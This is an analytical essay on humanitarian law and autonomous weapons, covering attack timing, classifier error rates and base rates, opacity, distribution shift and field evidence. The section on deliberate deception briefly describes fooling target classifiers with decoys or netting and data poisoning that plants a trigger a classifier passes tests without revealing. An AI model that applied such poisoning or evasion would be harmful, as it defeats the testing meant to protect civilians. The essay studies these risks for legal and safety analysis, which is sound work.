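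Boulanin and colleagues describe two ways to determine when an attack starts. One is to find when it first directly endangers a person or object, which could be when the weapon selects a target, when it first identifies a possible one, or when it is activated and starts comparing sensor data with its target profile. The other is to find the act that sets the attack in motion. By analogy with laying a mine, that act is probably activation, except perhaps for a weapon that someone activates far from its operating area and that starts searching only once it arrives.

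The ICRC also treats an attack as starting when the weapon is activated, and it counts each selection and engagement of a target as a separate attack. It chooses activation partly by comparison with mines and partly because only people can make the assessments the law requires, and no person takes part in selecting the target after activation. On this view, someone who launches a drone with four missiles may be starting four attacks whose targets nobody yet knows.

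The United States had already argued in its 2019 paper that one firing might be only part of an attack and that "mere activation" might not be an attack at all. Some experts at the Stockholm workshop insisted that "every shot is an attack".

The ICRC's view of when an attack begins fits the law better. If the attack began only at the strike, an army could argue that its duty to verify the target had not yet arisen at launch, and by the time it arose nobody could carry it out. In practice the two sides are closer than their definitions suggest, because under the US commentaries of 2020, commanders should also consider the civilians present throughout the area and period in which the weapon is expected to operate.

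The ICRC and the United States differ more over how much certainty is enough. The ICRC requires users to ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful, whatever triggers them, throughout the area and period of operation. The United States asks for "sufficient reliability" in selecting targets and for expected civilian harm that is not excessive. Taken literally, the ICRC's requirement would rule out ordinary artillery, since any shell can go astray. The ICRC softens it by asking users to account for changes that are "reasonably foreseeable", which certainly include soldiers getting off a bus within an hour.

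### Limits on area, time and target type

Because nobody can examine every possible strike one by one, the ICRC concludes that users must narrow the range of possible outcomes. It calls for limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes, and wants armies to use these weapons only where civilians are absent.

Limits on area and time can greatly reduce what a commander needs to know. A munition that flies at 80 kilometres an hour for 30 minutes could be anywhere within 40 kilometres of its launch point, a circle of about 5,000 square kilometres. The strip along the road in the tank case covers 20 square kilometres. A reconnaissance drone might give a commander a fairly recent picture of the strip, but is unlikely to do so for the whole circle. The organisation Article 36 points out that the area in which a weapon searches can be smaller than its range, so a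 long-range munition can fly past several towns with its targeting function switched off.

States disagree about how long before a strike the user may make the legal judgement. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2019) recorded a view that human judgements must be made close in time to the attack to be meaningful. According to Bruun and colleagues, the United States and Britain argue that people can make them earlier if the technology and circumstances allow. No single interval would suit every target, because a fixed military radar may keep the same legal status for weeks, while the status of the bus changed within an hour.

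Wood (2025) accepts in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that distinction restricts how, when and where armies may use autonomous weapons, but denies that it supports a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. Several of the experts in Stockholm likewise thought that the law restricts these weapons mainly through the rule on indiscriminate use. The ICRC's reasoning supports this view for most weapons that attack a class of targets, because a limit on where an army may send a weapon would be pointless if the army could not lawfully use it anywhere.

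The reply works only if the weapon can obey the limits and its profile is narrow enough for those limits to help. The NGO Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that responds to the heat of any vehicle engine. Over a closed military road it might hit only armoured vehicles, but in mixed traffic it would also attack civilian ones. If an army bought it only for use in mixed traffic, every expected use would be indiscriminate, and the weapon would be unlawful even under the ICRC's more lenient 2022 wording.

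A weapon built to attack buses in inhabited areas is also indiscriminate by nature, however accurate its classifier, because its sensors cannot detect what makes a particular bus a target. A weapon that attacks tanks is not indiscriminate merely because it selects which tank to hit, if its users can limit it to a place and time in which they know whose tanks are there.

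## What error rates can and cannot show

An army can direct a weapon at enemy tanks in a valley only if the weapon recognises tanks well enough. Engineers usually express how well a classifier recognises its targets as a percentage, but several different percentages are called accuracy or error rate. The same classifier searching the same district can score 98 per cent on one of them and 32 per cent on another.

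### From test results to correct strikes

Four quantities matter here:

- Sensitivity is the share of real targets that the classifier labels as targets.
- The false positive rate is the share of protected objects that it labels as targets.
- The base rate is the share of all the objects it meets that are real targets.
- Precision is the share of the objects it labels as targets that really are targets.

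Engineers can estimate sensitivity and the false positive rate on a test range. The base rate depends on who is driving around in the place where the army sends the weapon. Precision follows from the other three. Call the sensitivity s, the false positive rate f and the base rate b, and suppose that the weapon meets N vehicles. It meets b × N military vehicles and labels s × b × N of them as targets. It also meets (1 − b) × N civilian vehicles and labels f × (1 − b) × N of those as targets. Precision is the first number of labels divided by the total, and N cancels out:

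precision = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

A hypothetical weapon strikes every vehicle that its classifier flags as military. The classifier flags 95 per cent of military vehicles and, wrongly, 2 per cent of civilian ones. In a district with 10 military and 990 civilian vehicles, it flags on average 9.5 military vehicles and 19.8 civilian ones, so only about a third of the weapon's strikes are correct. On a road with 10 vehicles of each kind, the same weapon flags on average 9.5 military vehicles and 0.2 civilian ones, and about 98 per cent of its strikes are correct.

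| Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Correct strikes | Wrong strikes | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 9.5 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.2 | 98% |
| 10 | 25 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 95% |
| 10 | 475 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 990 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 20 | 0% |

These figures assume that the army launches enough munitions to strike everything the classifier flags. A single munition dives on the first vehicle it flags. If it meets the vehicles in random order, the first one it flags in the crowded district also has about a one-in-three chance of being military.

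The ratio of correct to wrong strikes equals s/f multiplied by the ratio of military to civilian vehicles. Here s/f is 47.5, so the classifier multiplies the odds of a correct strike by 47.5 compared with picking vehicles at random. But with 99 civilian vehicles for every military one, most strikes would still be wrong. For 19 strikes in 20 to be correct, there can be at most 2.5 civilian vehicles for every military one. To be right that often in the crowded district, the classifier would need a false positive rate of about 0.05 per cent, or one civilian vehicle in 2,000.

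A confidence score must also be corrected for how common the target is. Suppose a classifier gives an image a score of 0.94 for "tank", and this is an accurate probability where half of all vehicles are tanks, as in the training images. Where one vehicle in 100 is a tank, the probability that the same image shows a tank is only about 14 per cent.

"Accuracy" often means the share of all labels that are correct, and this figure can mislead. In the crowded district the classifier labels about 980 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, so it is 98 per cent accurate. Software that labelled every vehicle civilian would be 99 per cent accurate. The legal scholars Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, cite PatScan, a doorway scanner that identifies the type of weapon a person is carrying with nearly 95 per cent accuracy, and see an obvious military use for it. If the scanner was also wrong 5 per cent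 of the time about whether someone was armed, and one person in 100 was armed, only about 16 per cent of the people it flagged would have a weapon.

Legal writing can blur the same distinction. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf 2025) discusses software that proposes targets to a human operator. It defines the "rate of false positives" as the rate at which non-targets are classified as targets, but its examples mostly use the phrase for the share of proposed targets that are wrong. In the crowded district, the first figure is 2 per cent and the second is 68 per cent. A commander who mistook the first for the second would expect one strike in 50 to be wrong, when about two in three would be.

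Wolf's main example is Lavender. According to a 2024 report in *+972 Magazine*, the Israeli army used this system to rate most of Gaza's 2.33 million residents by how likely they were to be militants. Wolf notes that the report's facts are disputed. Even a false positive rate of 1 per cent among so many people would put roughly 23,000 civilians on a target list.

### Why no single rate belongs to the weapon

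An army could hardly claim to be directing the hypothetical weapon at military objectives in the crowded district, where two in three strikes would hit civilian vehicles. It would have a good case on the road with 10 vehicles of each kind. A lawyer therefore needs to know the base rates in the places where the army expects to use the weapon, as well as the test results, to judge whether it is indiscriminate by nature.

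*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* applies the point to anti-tank weapons that sometimes mistake heavy construction vehicles for tanks. Wood holds that sending them where civilians drive such vehicles may break the law, but that the weapons themselves remain lawful. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, also by Wood, takes the same view of unreliable weapons generally. The arithmetic supports this view for a weapon that has at least one genuine use where military vehicles are common, but not for one that an army buys only for busy streets, because the base rate of military vehicles is then low in every expected use.

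A classifier with no skill can still have high precision where nearly all vehicles are military. If it flagged the same share of civilian vehicles as of military ones, s/f would be 1 and its precision would equal the base rate. An anti-vehicle mine works in roughly this way when both lorries and armoured cars are heavy enough to set it off. On a closed military road nearly all its victims are military because the fence and the sentries keep civilians out.

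The false positive rate also changes from place to place, because it is an average over many kinds of object and the mix differs. Suppose 6 per cent of the civilian vehicles in a test are tractors, and the classifier flags 30 per cent of tractors but only 0.2 per cent of other civilian vehicles. Its false positive rate in the test is about 2 per cent. In a farming area where half the civilian vehicles are tractors, the same classifier flags about 15 per cent. This matters more as armies use the software more widely. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) describes the spread of modern AI into more operational contexts as a more urgent problem than autonomy.

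An army has to learn the base rate from reconnaissance, and its estimate can go out of date within minutes. If the 10 military vehicles leave the district before the munitions arrive, every strike will be on the wrong target, however well the classifier performed in testing. Breeze (2023), in evidence to a British parliamentary inquiry, argues that autonomous weapons need an intelligence standard for targeting to comply with humanitarian law. The example shows one reason for such a standard, since better information about who is in the area can raise precision more than better software.

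### Scatter and mistaken recognition

A rocket's misses are scattered around its aim point, so people are safer the farther they live from it. A commander who knows the rocket's circular error probable can draw the area where it is likely to land on a map and see whose houses are inside.

Being far from a military target does not protect civilians from a classifier's errors. The munition may precisely hit the vehicle it selects, but that vehicle may be anywhere in the search area. If the network tends to misclassify tractors as tanks, a farmer on a tractor 10 kilometres from the nearest tank could be in more danger than a van driver two streets from that tank.

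Errors also repeat differently in rockets and in weapons that use machine learning. Much of a rocket's scatter comes from causes that vary from shot to shot, although a wrong coordinate or a misjudged wind shifts a whole salvo. Copies of one trained model contain the same internal numbers and give the same score to the same image, so their errors tend to occur together. Statisticians call such errors correlated.

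Suppose that 100 munitions each pass one civilian lorry of the same model, and that the false positive rate is 2 per cent. If the errors are independent, the munitions hit about two lorries on average, and seldom more than five. If the errors are perfectly correlated, there is a 98 per cent chance that they hit no lorries and a 2 per cent chance that they hit all 100. The average is two in both cases, so an average error rate cannot distinguish frequent small numbers of mistaken strikes from a rare mass killing. Real munitions would fall somewhere in between, because the viewing angle and light would differ for each lorry.

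Correlated errors also make some safeguards weaker than they look. Requiring two munitions with the same software to classify a target the same way before either strikes adds little protection if both have the same view of it. The M85 bomblet had a similar flaw, because a single cause could make both its fuse and its back-up fail. A different kind of sensor, or a person who looks at the image, is more likely to catch the error.

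The number of wrong strikes after the first depends on how quickly somebody notices the error. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Paul Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a system could do before a person corrects it. A supervisor may not prevent the first error but may be able to stop the next one, which nobody can do with a fully autonomous weapon. In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, Scharre warns that large numbers of weapons of the same type could fail at once if they share a fault.

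The American air-defence system Patriot gives an early indication of the problem, although its classification rules were not learned from examples. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The official report on the first, a British Tornado, found that the missile's computer routines had enabled the error, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. On 2 April another battery's software classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Its operator switched the launchers to operate mode without examining the track, and the system fired a few seconds later, killing the pilot. *Redefining Human Control*, by the US research organisation CNA (2018), describes this second case and attributes it to errors by both the operator and the machine.

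Soldiers' errors can be correlated too, because soldiers share training, rumours and expectations. A shared software fault has the advantage that engineers who find it can correct every copy, but this helps only if they find it before the munitions are launched.

### How often soldiers misidentify people

CNA found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In these cases, soldiers fired at civilians they believed were military targets. Most of the other casualties were bystanders to attacks on real targets.

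On 15 May 2011, US soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province saw four people who seemed to be digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge. Fighters had attacked the soldiers every day of the previous week. None of the four people wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung over the back. The commander approved an attack, which killed one girl and wounded four, all aged 6 to 17. They had been cutting grass with sickles and using their headscarves to carry it.

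The error can also arise after someone has correctly recognised civilians. In February 2010 the crew of a Predator drone in Uruzgan province followed three vehicles, two of them for about three and a half hours. Image analysts watching the same video told the crew that children were present, but this information never reached the ground forces deciding whether to attack. Helicopters then fired on the convoy, causing 23 civilian casualties. A study of how well people recognise children in drone footage would not have predicted that failure.

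Soldiers also mistake their own side for the enemy. CNA attributes 19 of the 109 US casualties (17 per cent) in the major combat phase in Iraq in 2003 to friendly fire. Trabucco and Heller cite figures for the 1991 Gulf War in which friendly fire accounted for 24 per cent of American casualties and 27 of the 35 Bradley fighting vehicles and Abrams tanks that US forces lost.

These figures are shares of the harm done, not error rates in the sense used for classifiers, because they leave out everyone whom soldiers saw and correctly spared. If soldiers at a checkpoint see 1,000 vehicles a day and wrongly fire on one a month, their false positive rate is about one in 30,000. A classifier's false positive rate of 2 per cent would be 600 times as high, even if misidentification caused all the civilian casualties at the checkpoint. The Gulf War figure is similarly hard to interpret, since friendly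 fire makes up a large share of losses when the enemy destroys few vehicles.

Trabucco and Heller overstate CNA's finding when they write that misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in the war, because CNA counted only casualties that US forces caused. They mainly argue that lawyers compare machines with an idealised soldier. They want researchers to take each rule of humanitarian law and list the mental tasks needed to obey it. Researchers would then assess how well machines and soldiers now perform those tasks, estimate how far each could improve, and identify the situations in which one does better.

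They sketch this for two cases. In one, a civilian truck carrying building supplies stands in an area where enemy forces operate. The attacker has to recognise it as a vehicle, as a truck, as civilian and as carrying civilian goods. A soldier or machine that got each of these right 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right only about 81 per cent of the time. The other case is based on the girls in Kunar.

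Psychological evidence does cast doubt on soldiers' ability to identify targets. Noise, heat, lack of sleep and fear all impair judgement, and gunners make more mistakes when they have to do another task at the same time. Soldiers expect to see the enemy, so they tend to take an unfamiliar vehicle for an enemy one. In one set of experiments, people holding a gun were more likely to think that an object in someone else's hand was a gun. A machine does not tire or fear for its life, so it could wait for a better view.

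But machines can acquire similar faults from their training. Shaya's radar network, which used the terrain to identify vehicles, also relied on an association that might not hold elsewhere. Trabucco and Heller accept that current systems would struggle to recognise objects in many combat situations, especially in dense cities. They describe their comparison as impressionistic and conclude only that machines will eventually do better in some situations. That is plausible, but neither their evidence nor CNA's shows that any existing weapon does better.

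Human performance can also improve. Trabucco and Heller doubt that training can remove soldiers' biases in the heat of combat. CNA's evidence suggests that commanders can avoid this problem by leaving soldiers fewer decisions to make during combat. In 2009 the international force in Afghanistan began observing normal civilian activity before operations and planning alternatives to air strikes and artillery. The civilian casualties it caused fell over time, without apparent harm to its missions. A machine that matches soldiers' performance in 2008 might therefore do worse than soldiers under better rules.

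Comparisons also depend on the kind of attack. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after mistaking it for another building, and in 1994 US fighters shot down two American helicopters over Iraq. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Cummings treats the embassy bombing as a case of relatively low uncertainty, because the intended target was known and could not move, and the helicopter shootdown as one of high uncertainty. Cummings considers autonomous weapons unable, for now, to handle high-uncertainty attacks. Good image recognition would not have prevented the embassy bombing if the planners had still given the weapon the wrong address.

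### Proposed benchmarks

Humanitarian law sets no numerical limit on how often a weapon may misidentify its target. Bruun and colleagues report that acceptable accuracy depends on the context and that experts understand it differently. Three kinds of benchmark could serve as a standard.

A fixed limit on errors would be the easiest standard to apply. States have already set a maximum failure rate for the self-destruct devices on scattered anti-personnel mines, so they could in principle agree on a maximum error rate for classifiers. But a false positive limit of 2 per cent or more would allow the invented weapon into the crowded district. A minimum precision would avoid this, but an inspector could not check it without knowing where the army would use the weapon. With either limit, armies might stop improving the software once they had met it. Testers would also need a great many trials to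 confirm a very low error rate.

A number would also count all mistakes equally, whether the munition hits an empty van or a full bus. Wolf asks what probability is enough to treat someone as a target but does not name one. Wolf says the duty to verify targets depends partly on how burdensome a precaution is and how much harm it avoids. Halving the error rate spares ten civilians per hundred people flagged if two in ten proposed targets are wrong, but one per two hundred if one in a hundred is wrong. Wolf adds that using a method may amount to an indiscriminate attack if an extremely high share of its targets are wrong and operators do not correct them, but gives no figure for that share either.

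Requiring a weapon to match a reasonable soldier has more support in the law. Wood suggests that a weapon used against uniformed troops should recognise uniforms about as well as a human combatant in a similar situation. However, the law judges soldiers by whether they acted reasonably, not by their error rate. The ICTY held in the *Galić* case, which *New capabilities in warfare* (2013) quotes, that nobody may attack a normally civilian object when it is "not reasonable to believe" that it is contributing to military action. Under the Rendulic rule, from a war crimes trial after the Second World War, courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. A soldier can therefore be wrong and still have acted lawfully. Nobody has measured how often reasonable soldiers are wrong, so a machine's error rate cannot be compared with theirs.

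It is also unclear which soldier a machine should be compared with. Wood points out that an infantryman clearing a trench can see much more than a pilot overhead, and that the law holds them to different standards. A machine that matched the pilot could fall far short of the infantryman. Machines should arguably be held to a higher standard than soldiers, because the law tolerates honest mistakes partly on account of fear and haste, and a drone has no life to protect. Equal average error rates would also conceal correlated errors, since 100 soldiers are less likely than 100 copies of one model to make the same mistake on the same day.

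The third proposal is to compare the weapon with the best available alternative. CNA suggests that if autonomous weapons prove to have a lower rate of mistaken engagements than other weapons, using them might count as one of the feasible precautions attackers must take. Trabucco and Heller go further, arguing that states that have the better weapon will have to use it.

Wood gives the example of an enemy headquarters in a city, with five to ten civilians among the staff. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers and, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, three to five of the civilians. Wood concludes that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be too, and that the attacker would have to choose the drone.

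If the drone stays inside the building and the estimate of its errors is realistic, this is hard to dispute as a matter of saving lives. But the argument depends on the drone being a lawful option, and lawyers disagree about whether shooting a cleaner whom the software mistakes for a soldier is incidental harm or an attack on a civilian. The comparison also leaves out how often armies would attack. If a drone makes half as many mistakes per strike as the older weapon but commanders use it three times as often, it harms 50% more civilians.

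Comparing weapons also does not establish a minimum standard for lawful use. If an army has only a rocket that cannot hit the right street and a drone that cannot tell lorries from tanks, one will still be the better choice, even though using either there would be unlawful.

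## Opaque, changing and unpredictable classifiers

An army can keep a poor classifier away from the people it would endanger, but only if someone knows what mistakes it will probably make. The ICRC doubts that anyone can know this for some machine-learning systems, and it concludes that weapons relying on them are unlawful wherever an army uses them. This is the strongest argument for banning the weapon itself rather than careless launches.

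### The argument step by step

The ICRC set out the argument in its October 2025 position paper and reissued it in March 2026. It does not number its premises, but there are four:

1. A user can direct a weapon at a specific military objective, and limit its effects, only by foreseeing what it will strike.
2. Some autonomous weapons work so opaquely that the user cannot understand, predict or explain their output.
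3. Launching such a weapon is "tantamount to blind firing".
4. The cause is the weapon's design, performance or operating features, and not a particular place or a careless crew.

If all four hold, the weapon is indiscriminate by nature. The ICRC concludes in the main text that opacity makes a weapon indiscriminate by nature, but in the summary it added in March 2026, it writes only that opacity "potentially" does so.

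The wording also changes, which affects how much the argument covers. A user who cannot "understand, predict or explain" a weapon's output can, on the most natural reading, do none of the three. But the treaty ban that the ICRC proposes would cover weapons whose effects cannot be "sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". Taken literally, this includes a weapon that fails only one of these tests, such as a highly predictable weapon that nobody can explain. A new treaty may go further than existing law, but the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) presents draft treaty wording on predictability and explainability as an expression of the existing ban.

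### How much foresight the law requires

Humanitarian law does not require commanders to be certain. Bruun and colleagues report that states seem to agree on this, and that commanders must judge in good faith on the information reasonably available to them. States and experts have suggested that the user of an autonomous weapon should be "reasonably certain" or have "sufficient assurance" of its effects. The ICRC's 1987 commentary is stricter about identifying targets and requires commanders to seek more information if they have even slight doubt.

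*Algorithmic fog of war*, a law article on opaque AI in weapons, repeats a much harsher test from earlier writers, under which a weapon is unlawful if there is more than a remote possibility that it will behave unforeseeably. Few guided missiles would pass this test in a war where the enemy jams their signals. The article accepts that the law does not demand perfect accuracy, and it cites the view that lawyers should judge a weapon by its overall performance and not by one malfunction. The law is therefore better read as requiring reasonable foresight of how a weapon will behave than as requiring near-certainty.

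The experts at the 2022 Stockholm workshop said users should know what kinds of people or objects the weapon could strike in its area and period of operation, what influences whether and when it strikes, and what conditions affect how it works. Users should also know how they can intervene, what affects whether the attack is lawful, and how likely the weapon is to malfunction or misidentify a target. None of this requires knowledge of a network's internal numbers. Several experts thought it neither legally nor practically feasible to expect users to know in depth how engineers had programmed a weapon.

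Bruun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of unpredictability, drawing on a 2020 study by Holland Michel for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. Technical unpredictability concerns whether a system will perform a task as it did in testing, in earlier use or on its training data. User unpredictability concerns whether the person using the system can foresee its effects. This also depends on the mission and the surroundings.

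A weapon can be technically predictable but unpredictable to its user. The munition that mistakes tractors for tanks is technically predictable if it misclassifies three in ten tractors in every test and every battle, but a commander who never received the test report will still be surprised when it hits a tractor. Giving the commander the report solves that problem, so this sort of user unpredictability cannot make a weapon indiscriminate by nature. Technical unpredictability is the more serious problem for the ban, because briefing the commander does not remove it.

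The experts broadly agreed that the law bans a weapon that is "predictably unpredictable". Several gave the example of one that "targets everything that moves". This is an odd example, since such a weapon's targets are predictable. It is indiscriminate because its target profile is far too wide. Being able to predict what a weapon will strike is therefore necessary for directing it, but not sufficient.

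### Whether a user must be able to explain the weapon

The ICRC compares autonomous weapons with guided bombs. Before an attack, the user of a guided bomb must know whether it follows satellite signals or a laser, because the enemy can disrupt satellite guidance with false signals and block a laser with smoke. According to the ICRC, the user of an autonomous weapon must likewise understand what its sensors measure, what its target profile is, and how darkness, weather or enemy countermeasures might affect them. A user can know all this without being able to explain how a neural network classified a particular image as a tank.

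Hughes, writing as a doctoral researcher in law at Lancaster University, accepts that armies could lawfully use deep learning to recognise targets in some very narrow circumstances, but concludes that they should keep it out of fully autonomous weapons unless engineers can make it explainable and able to interpret the context of a targeting decision. One reason is that such an algorithm can appear to work as intended when it does not. *Algorithmic fog of war* treats opacity as a matter of degree. With some models, engineers can roughly rank the inputs by importance, while others give them no information. The article finds only fully opaque systems inconsistent with humanitarian law.

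The best reason to want explanations is that they improve predictions about untested conditions. Shaya compared two networks with identical scores on the ordinary MSTAR test, one pretrained on photographs and the other on radar images. When Shaya blanked out the vehicles, the network pretrained on radar images scored about six points higher than the other, so it relied more on the terrain, which nobody could have told from the ordinary scores.

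Blanking out part of an image gives a crude explanation of how a network classified it, because it shows where the useful information was. Engineers can also learn from this that the network may fail in new surroundings. An explanation adds much less if an army has tested a weapon thoroughly in a narrow range of conditions and uses it only within them.

Human judgement is opaque too. *Algorithmic fog of war* compares some military judgements to riding a bicycle, which people can do without being able to explain how. Similarly, a soldier who recognises a tank could not list the steps. But commanders have long experience of how soldiers go wrong, and a soldier can mention a doubt before firing. A network that assigns a score of 0.99 to a truck on unfamiliar ground gives no such warning. This difference is a reason to test networks more widely than soldiers, but it does not show that the law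 requires an explanation for its own sake.

### Whether a measured probability is a prediction

The ICRC believes nobody can know absolutely how a complex swarm will perform, so users would have to rely on probability distributions tied to the expected conditions. The ICRC finds it "difficult to accept" that a commander could reasonably anticipate the swarm's effects from these.

This objection would also apply to artillery. Artillery accuracy is stated in terms of probability, as circular error probable, and no gunner knows where a particular shell will land, but the law has never treated artillery as indiscriminate by nature for that reason. The ICRC itself asks users to account only for "reasonably foreseeable" changes, which is a lower standard than certainty.

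A measured probability carries over to new conditions less well for a classifier than for a gun. Firing tables give a shell's scatter at each range, and gunners know that wind and air temperature matter, but nobody has a complete list of the conditions that matter to a learned classifier. *Algorithmic fog of war* cites an engineering definition of reliability as the probability of satisfactory performance under specified operating conditions, and those conditions are hard to specify for a classifier.

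Even under fixed conditions, showing that errors are rare takes many trials. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags a share f of civilian vehicles, and testers show it n independently chosen civilian vehicles. The chance that it flags none of them is (1 − f)ⁿ. If f is 0.05 per cent, the rate required for a crowded district in the earlier example, and n is 6,000, that chance is about 5 per cent. Testing 6,000 vehicles without a false flag is therefore fairly good evidence that the true rate is no higher than one in 2,000.

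Six thousand pictures of 40 vehicles would not be enough to establish a classifier's error rate, because the pictures are not independent. Shaya notes that radar images of the same vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates. Pictures of 6,000 different vehicles filmed in summer would not show how often the classifier errs in snow. Testers can use an error rate measured in one set of conditions to predict errors in another only if there is evidence that the difference does not matter.

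### What happens when conditions change

Engineers distinguish several kinds of distribution shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses x for the input, here a sensor image, and y for its correct label.

| Kind of shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x), the images the sensor records | A network trained on daytime images flies at night |
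| Label shift | p(y), how common each label is, while the images for each label stay alike | Military vehicles leave a district and civilians return |
| Concept shift | p(y\|x), the correct label for the same image | Soldiers get off a bus and evacuees get on |

Label shift changes a weapon's precision, but users can calculate the change from the base rate. Better recognition does not solve concept shift, because the image looks the same before and after the shift. Opacity matters most for covariate shift, which can change the classifier's sensitivity and false positive rate.

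Shaya measured the effect of one covariate shift, a change in the angle at which a radar looks down at a vehicle, which alters the image. Shaya trained networks on 14 different combinations of four angles between 15 and 60 degrees, using 230 images of each of 40 vehicle types each time, and tested them at the angles left out. Networks trained at one angle scored 83 to 89 per cent on unused images from that angle. The average fell to 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help.

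These losses are severe but fairly regular, and an operator can know the angle in advance. A manual could list the expected accuracy at each angle, as a firing table lists scatter at each range, and operators could use it without an explanation of how the network works. Testers would have to measure each combination, though, because scores at a gap of 15 degrees ranged from 37 to 73 per cent.

The effect of new terrain was harder to foresee, because an operator can measure a radar angle in degrees but has no comparable scale for how much one village differs from another. In Shaya's experiment, the training images showed sandstone and bare soil, and the test images showed factory, urban and woodland scenes. With the vehicle hidden, a network scored 75.6 per cent on the familiar scenes and 6.9 per cent on the new ones, so background clues that had helped on familiar terrain were almost useless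 elsewhere.

*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detectors trained on civilian images could work on military footage. The researchers, from European research institutes and defence companies, used 3,316 frames from 80 videos filmed in France and Norway, partly in snow. The vehicles included T-72 tanks, armoured carriers and ordinary cars. The footage was not public, so none of the eight detector families could have been trained on it.

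The best detector had an average precision of nearly 30 per cent. Average precision combines the share of real objects that a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct, across all confidence thresholds, and a perfect detector would score 100 per cent. The test was easier than a weapon's task in one way, because military and civilian vehicles counted as one class and the detectors did not have to tell a tank from a car. But the detectors were also at a disadvantage, because an army would train a weapon's detector on its own military images. The researchers conclude that such training is still crucial.

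They also trained the detectors further on drone images of Chinese cities, which improved the results on footage from the air but worsened them on footage from the ground. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn of a similar effect in weapons. A model trained on many landscapes but checked only in temperate Europe might do badly in the tropics, and repeated tuning for one theatre could make it worse elsewhere.

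An army could try to notice such failures as they happen by watching the classifier's outputs. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) analyses methods that estimate a detector's performance from its own outputs, without the right answers. These methods tend to overestimate performance under distribution shift, so an operator who relied on them would be too confident when conditions had become unfamiliar. The paper proposes a more accurate method, which compares the detector's outputs with the mix of labels in its training data. But the true mix of tanks and lorries also changes on a battlefield, so this comparison might give false alarms.

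*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) assesses methods for monitoring models on drones by both their delay and how well they detect a shift. Delay matters for a weapon because a warning is useless after the strike. A munition that reliably aborted its attacks in unfamiliar conditions would address much of the ICRC's concern, even if nobody could explain its classifier.

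### Deliberate deception

Test results are a poorer guide to how a classifier will perform in war than the experiments on changing conditions suggest, because an enemy will look for the classifier's weaknesses and exploit them. In an ordinary test, the error rate is an average over images that nobody chose to mislead the classifier. If a classifier misses 5 per cent of tanks in tests but a certain pattern of netting hides any tank from it, the share it misses could approach 100 per cent once the enemy learns the pattern.

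That failure would mainly hurt the attacker. Civilians are in more danger when the enemy uses decoys, such as dummy tanks left between houses, or when something attached to ordinary vehicles happens to resemble a military feature. Hughes notes that camouflage is a lawful ruse, so an attacker has to expect it. The ICRC counts spoofing, hacking and other countermeasures among the reasons autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, and requires users to consider how a weapon will react to them.

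Shaya did not test deliberate deception. But a network that identifies vehicles partly by the ground beneath them can presumably be misled by moving a vehicle to different ground, which takes an enemy almost no effort.

Some defences against deception make a weapon harder for its own users to predict. *Algorithmic fog of war* describes designers adding randomness to a system so that opponents cannot learn and exploit its patterns. The article also mentions data poisoning, in which an enemy tampers with the training examples. A poisoned classifier could pass every test that did not include the enemy's chosen trigger.

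### What is known from the field

Lists of deployed systems are easier to find than measurements of how well they work. Simmons-Edler and colleagues compiled a list from public information from 2019 to 2024 that gives each system's developer, use and status but not its accuracy. It includes Project Maven, a US system that supports commanders; Israel's Lavender; and two drones, the Russian Lancet and the Ukrainian Saker Scout. The Lancet reportedly has AI-based targeting, and Russia has used it widely in Ukraine.

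Maven and Lavender make suggestions that a person can still reject, so an accuracy figure for either would not show how a munition performs when nobody checks. The final strikes could also be more or less accurate than the software, depending on how many mistakes the people checking catch and how many good suggestions they reject.

Armies that use autonomous munitions may not know the weapons' error rates either. A loitering munition destroys itself and any images stored on board, and armies value autonomy partly because it works when the enemy has jammed the radio link that would carry the video. Footage that survives shows what the weapon struck, so it can help to estimate precision, but not the false positive rate, which also depends on how many civilian vehicles the weapon correctly ignored. The US count of vehicles that SADARM shells destroyed in Iraq also left out that number. Armies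 therefore take longer to correct wrong predictions about a classifier from combat experience than to correct a gunner's aim.

### When blind firing makes the weapon itself unlawful

The ICRC also applies the comparison with blind firing to autonomous weapons that are not indiscriminate by nature. A commander who launches one without sufficiently understanding its effects in the circumstances violates the ban on indiscriminate attacks, as does a soldier who fires a rifle blindly into a village. The comparison therefore shows only that an attack is unlawful. The weapon itself would be indiscriminate by nature only if this lack of understanding existed in every expected use, or, under the ICRC's 2025 wording, in at least one.

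Even when a weapon's classifier is opaque, engineers can write its geographical boundary and time limit as ordinary instructions that anyone can check. If these limits work and only enemy tanks are inside the area, the user knows what the weapon can strike without knowing how it recognises a tank. Jamming might break the boundary by disrupting navigation, but that would be a fault in the navigation rather than the classifier.

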